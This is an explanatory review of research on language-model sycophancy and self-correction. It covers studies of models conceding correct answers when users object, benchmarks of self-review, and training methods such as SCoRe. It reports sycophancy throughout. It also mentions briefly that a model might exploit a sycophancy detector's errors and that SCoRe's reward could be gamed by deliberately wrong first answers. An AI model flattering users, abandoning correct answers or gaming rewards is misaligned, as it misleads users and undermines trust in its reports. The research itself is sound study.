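A user's wording can affect how readily a model agrees. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same ideas phrased as questions and as statements, covering topics such as hobbies, relationships and health. Questions produced almost no sycophancy, while statements raised it by an average of 24 percentage points. The models agreed most with users who wrote "I am convinced" and less with those who wrote "I believe" or just stated the claim.

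The researchers then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy much more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting, so that the answering model saw only the question.

These were single messages on topics without a clear factual answer, so the study didn't test objections. The challenge experiments suggest that phrasing an objection as a question may not be enough to prevent a concession. "Are you sure?" was the more damaging challenge for GPT-5.2, and it still implies that the answer may be wrong. A more neutral question, such as "Which country produced more rice in 2020, China or India?", would remove that hint, though none of these studies tested this. A model that seldom flatters users may still give way when they object. AISI found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less sycophantic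 than GPT-4o, yet Sonnet abandoned 71% of its right answers when Saadat and Nemzer told it that it was wrong.

Developers can also change the training. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports an early attempt to do this by fine-tuning Google's Flan-PaLM models on artificial examples. The fine-tuned models repeated the user's opinion up to 10% less often on questions without a correct answer. Large enough models also stopped agreeing with users who endorsed obviously wrong sums.

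Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false claim. They calculate the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model more sycophantic. In the example with the score difference of 0.36, the penalty would be 0.36. They haven't tested this minimal penalty in training, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with false claims, and a model might learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

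Another option is to change the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data for cases where the user is wrong and giving more weight to ratings that favour a correction. Kim and colleagues suggest training models to reply in a "Yes, but" pattern, which acknowledges the user's concern and keeps the answer. They noticed this pattern in the more resistant Gemini models, while Claude models tended to write "Yes, and" and then concede. All the models used phrases such as "You raise a valid point", so politeness doesn't seem to be the problem. But Kim and colleagues haven't shown that training on the pattern would help, and a model that always wrote "Yes, but" would also defend its errors.

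Giving a model its estimated confidence as it replies, so that it defends an answer only when it is confident, had worked for ordinary chat models but failed for reasoning models. When Li and colleagues tried it on reasoning models, random confidence values worked better than the measured ones. After reasoning at length, the models were confident in almost everything, and their confidence had a correlation of only 0.07 with whether they were right.

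## How reliably models correct their own errors

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model to check it without claiming that it is wrong. The request adds no information about the answer, so any improvement has to come from the model. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. The model has to detect that there is an error, locate it, and produce something better. If it sees an error where there is none, it can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

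Whether a review helps therefore depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. If a share a of the first answers is right, and the review fixes a share f of the wrong ones and spoils a share b of the right ones, accuracy changes by

(1 − a)f − ab

Suppose a model reviews its own answers, and the review corrects 30% of its wrong answers but makes 10% of its right ones wrong. This would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 60%, but lower an initial accuracy of 90% to 84%. The review helps only if initial accuracy is below f / (f + b), where f is the share of wrong answers it corrects and b is the share of right answers it makes wrong. In this example, the threshold is 75%.

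### The 2023 baseline

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four models on question sets where earlier studies had reported large gains from having models review their own answers. The sets covered school mathematics (GSM8K), common sense (CommonSenseQA), and recalling and combining facts (HotpotQA). Each model answered, critiqued its answer, and then answered again with the critique in its context. It could repeat the review once.

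| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two | Stopping once right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, facts | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, facts | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
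| GPT-4 Turbo, mathematics | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

The last column shows where the earlier gains came from. In those studies, the software compared each answer with the correct one and ended the review as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. Even random guessing does well under that rule. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would correct half of them within two rounds. Starting from GPT-3.5's 75.8%, it would reach 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 achieved under the same rule.

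When GPT-3.5 reviewed its work without being given the correct answers, it kept its first answer to 74.7% of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a correct one with a wrong one than the reverse. Some of the drops in the table are small, and Huang and colleagues gave every model except GPT-3.5 only 100 or 200 questions per set. But they tried three wordings of the review request on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none of them raised accuracy.

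Other gains came from weak first prompts. In one writing task, the review prompt gave fuller instructions than the first prompt, and the review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and the review lowered the score to 75.1.

### Finding an error and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues tested finding errors separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the errors were. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location, or correctly reported no error, only 52.9% of the time. Checking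 every step separately found more errors than checking the whole solution at once, but it also raised more false alarms, probably because each check was another chance for one.

To test repair, Tyen and colleagues deleted the wrong step and had PaLM 2 write a different one and continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made at most 11% of the right answers wrong. Rewriting a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of the wrong answers and usually made more of the right ones wrong. Giving the model the error's location also reveals that an error exists, so the model had to do only one of the three operations, the repair.

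Two years later, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to find the first error in a student's solution, even with a correct solution to compare it with.

A review can also improve accuracy without finding more errors. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether 1,000 reasoning steps were sound, and a round of correction raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7%. The published rates imply that 84 of the steps were unsound, so calling every step sound would have scored 91.6%. GPT-5-mini caught 18 of the unsound steps before the correction and 17 after it. Its accuracy rose only because it wrongly flagged fewer sound steps, 76 instead of 144.

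Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the early research and excluded results that depended on known answers or weak first attempts. They found no reliable evidence that a model could correct itself on general tasks using only feedback it had been prompted to write. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to review, such as those whose answers split into parts the model can check one by one. Self-correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback or had been fine-tuned on large amounts of data.

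### The model's error or the user's

Models often miss an error in their own text that they would catch in someone else's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the error is "The answer is 3". The model corrected the error when it was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when it was in the model's own reply.

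Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which it corrects its own errors less often than users' errors. A model that corrects 80% of users' errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were able to correct many of the errors they had left uncorrected.

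Tsui had inserted these errors, and many were very easy to correct. When he attributed models' own errors to the user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Even without the blind spot, then, models would leave most of their own errors uncorrected.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, found a similar effect with 30 problems in each of 12 combinations of model and subject. They left a wrong claim in the model's reasoning and asked for a check. In other versions, they first repeated the claim as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. Repeating it as a user's message raised GPT-4o's rate of openly rejecting the claim from 40% to 90%. But the extra copy also shows the model which claim to check. In a follow-up test on one model, part of the effect came from setting the claim apart with brackets or tags, and part from attributing it to another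 source. Final answers did not become more accurate, because the models had often already worked out the right result without mentioning the error.

### What review adds in newer models

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on seven question sets. The table gives average accuracy across models for some of these methods. RCI and Self-Refine have the model criticise and rewrite its answer. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) has it write and answer questions that test its draft. RARR looks up evidence and edits the answer to fit. Reflexion has the model review its answer repeatedly, with or without outside tools.

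| Method | HotpotQA, facts | GPQA, science | GSM8K, school mathematics | MATH, harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 80.8% | 18.6% | 86.5% | 75.1% |
| RCI | 79.7% | 20.0% | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Self-Refine | 85.5% | 40.7% | 91.7% | 81.8% |
| CoVe | 83.0% | 37.4% | 92.2% | 79.3% |
| Reflexion, no tools | 69.5% | 19.3% | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| Reflexion, tools | 88.0% | 26.9% | 89.9% | 81.4% |
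| RARR | 85.5% | 36.8% | 88.9% | 82.8% |

The largest gains, on GPQA, are the least convincing because the models' first answers can hardly have been their best. Those answers averaged 18.6%, and guessing among the four options would score 25%. The smaller gains on other question sets are more believable, though each set had only about 100 questions.

Tie and colleagues also measured how often two of the methods corrected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and how often they made its right answers wrong. On HotpotQA, CoVe corrected 52.1% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Because Claude was right 88.3% of the time at first, these rates imply a net gain in accuracy of only 0.2 percentage points.

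Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that the benefit of self-correction depends on whether the model can check the answer. One of their tasks is to make a logical formula true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Finding a solution may take a long search, but checking one takes only a pass through the formula. Multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, are at the other extreme, where answers are hard to check.

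| Model and task | Right before | Fixed | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, formulas | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, formulas | 60.7% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, formulas | 97.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, open reasoning questions | 35.3% | 14.1% | 2.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, open reasoning questions | 80.9% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 82.3% |
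| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert questions | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert questions | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

On the expert questions, Claude Haiku changed 77% of its few right answers, which looks more like guessing again than checking. The results on formulas are strong evidence that current models can correct themselves on a suitable task, so the blanket claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is out of date.

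Review also helped in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026), a November 2026 test on 170 mathematics problems. Self-Refine raised the average accuracy of four recent models from 42.2% to 50.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 23.5% to 30.6%, a net gain of 12 problems, but its first answers may not have been its best, given how low its starting accuracy was.

Strong models tend to gain less from self-correction, partly because they have fewer errors to fix, and those errors may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a small study of older models, the weaker models fixed 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as the strongest model did.

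Reasoning models often check an answer before the user sees it but rarely change it. *First Try Matters*, by Kang and colleagues, found that the text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens in the models it tested and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

*AhaPro* (2026) reports the same pattern for Chinese picture puzzles. On 68 puzzles, both Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max first favoured a wrong answer. Qwen 3.7 Plus ended with the right answer on 4 of these, and Qwen 3.8 Max on 10.

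Models can be worse at correcting their errors on open-ended tasks. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to write test questions that did not copy existing ones. Their second attempts passed more often overall, but 85% of reflection attempts repeated the original kind of failure. In one case, o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying while choosing a question that broke it. The reasoning models improved no more than the others.

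### Training for a better second attempt

A straightforward way to train self-correction is to fine-tune a model on wrong answers followed by right ones. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that the model learned to fix the errors in the training examples, but these differed from the errors it made after training. It also learned to change very little on its second attempt.

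Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts had the second problem too. A model can earn full reward by improving its answer, or by getting it right the first time and repeating it, and training drifted towards repetition. Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, works against this in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. This teaches it to make real changes. In the second stage, both attempts earn a reward, and the second also gets a bonus:

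bonus = α(r₂ − r₁)

r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. If α is 2, the bonus is 2 for fixing an error, −2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 for repeating a right answer.

Under this reward, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 over both attempts, while two right answers earn only 2, so a model could increase its reward by making its first answer wrong. That doesn't seem to have happened on mathematics, where first attempts improved. The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from MATH.

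| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues report that their training method, SCoRe, improved self-correction by 15.6 points. Before training, reviewing its answers lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points; afterward, review raised it by 4.4. Most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer correct answers. The share of problems changed from right to wrong fell by 14.4 points, while the share changed from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. On programming problems, where SCoRe was used to train the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, review raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, and much of the improvement from training came from fixing more errors.

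Developers of reasoning models usually reward only the final answer and give no separate reward for a second attempt. In GRPO, a common training algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt's reward is compared with the group's average. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and three of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.375, so a right attempt scores 0.625 above it and a wrong one 0.375 below. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely, including those in any false step, the "Wait" that follows it and the correction. The model therefore learns to check its work more often if attempts that include checking are right more often than those that don't.

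The resulting texts contain many checks. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in training sets. The typical example in ordinary chat data had none, while the median example had 30 in one large set of reasoning models' workings and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on just 5,306 such workings cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

Training a model on examples of rechecking may help mainly by improving its first answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on worked solutions with either one or six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. The solutions with six, which included more rechecking, raised final accuracy by about 4 points more than those with one. Almost all of that difference came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections.

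### Factual questions

A model can redo a calculation from the numbers it was given, but it can't work out a person's birthday from the question. If it never learned the date, further reasoning can only produce another guess. Review can still help when the model learned the fact but failed to retrieve it, because recognising a right answer may be easier than recalling one.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested self-correction on 7,227 trivia questions, with no written reasoning. Gemma 3 27B answered each question, judged whether its answer was correct, and then answered again. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The software always picked the most likely token, so the gain did not come from random sampling.

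Gemma's weak point was detecting its errors. It approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had approved, or about 49 of every 100 wrong answers. Between 28% and 40% of the changed answers were then right, so Gemma corrected 14 to 20 of every 100 wrong answers.

Gemma's stated confidence helped predict which errors it would detect, but not which it could fix. A probe on its activations just after the answer was slightly better at predicting which errors it could fix, with an AUROC of 0.61. So the activations contain a weak signal of whether the model can fix an error, which its stated confidence doesn't convey to the user.

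### Evidence from outside the model

Models are weakest at finding their own errors, and a tool can do this for them. When a program fails a test, the failure shows that there is an error, and the error message often gives the line number, so the model only has to fix it. Similarly, a search can show that a factual claim is wrong and also supply the correct answer.

In CorrectBench, Reflexion raised accuracy on HotpotQA by 7 points with tools and lowered it by 11 without them. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of tools, since Reflexion was built to use them and works badly when they are missing. CoVe, which uses no tools, gained 2 points on the same questions, and RARR gained 5.

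CoVe uses separate questions to get fresh evidence from the same model. After drafting a biography, the model might generate a question about where the scientist studied and answer it without relying on the draft. This helps against snowballing, but not if the model repeats the false answer.

Evidence of an error doesn't help if the model ignores it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes models that tested the web links in their own answers. Only 0.6% of the links in GPT-5.1's final answers were dead, but the figure for gpt-5-nano was 7.5% because it ran the test and then proposed the same dead links again, over as many as 14 rounds. Tools don't always help with mathematics either. A method called CoT-Tool lowered average accuracy from 42.2% to 39.6% in the November 2026 test.

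A second model can also check the text, which avoids a model's blind spot for its own errors. Tyen and colleagues trained a small model to locate errors, using tasks other than the one they tested it on. It beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of five tasks but found the right location at most 38% of the time. In simulations, repairs clearly did more good than harm only once location accuracy reached roughly 60% to 70%. A second model trained on similar texts may also share the first one's misconceptions.

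### Reviewing one answer or writing several

Reviewing an answer takes extra computation, which could instead go toward generating several answers and taking a majority vote. If each answer is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote of nine answers is right at least 73% of the time. Voting doesn't require the model to detect its own errors, but the answers have to be short enough to compare.

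Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on school mathematics problems, where a single answer was right 76.7% of the time. They then had three copies of the model debate by criticising one another's solutions, and compared this with voting, which chooses the most common answer among separate responses. With nine responses each, the debate was right 83.0% of the time and voting 88.2%. The debate's gain over a single answer may therefore have come from having several attempts rather than from the criticism.

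SCoRe provides the strongest evidence for review. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, voting on 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, correcting each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. However, the model had been specially trained to correct answers. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with voting, so their gains don't show that review is the best use of the computation.

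Like semantic entropy, voting fails when the model makes the same error every time. The model is also unlikely to correct such an error by reviewing its answer unaided, so it needs an outside source.

### What a changed answer tells the reader

A changed answer is most likely to be an improvement when the model can check the result. On the logical formulas, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 22.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 0.4% from right to wrong, so 98% of these changes were improvements. On the expert questions, only 53% of such changes by Gemini 2.5 Pro were improvements. Neither figure includes changes from one wrong answer to another.

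When a model changes a recalled fact on review, such as a date, readers have more reason to distrust the first answer than to trust the new one. Gemma's rates imply that about 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but when it replaced a wrong answer, the replacement was usually wrong too.

When a model reviews its answer and leaves it unchanged, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Gemma's answers were right 75.5% of the time before review, and the ones it approved were right only about 82% of the time, because it also approved most of its errors. A reasoning model's decision to keep an answer after rechecking it also adds little evidence, since it keeps most of its wrong answers too. Agreement with a search result is stronger evidence if the source is reliable, and so is a passed test if it covers the error in question.
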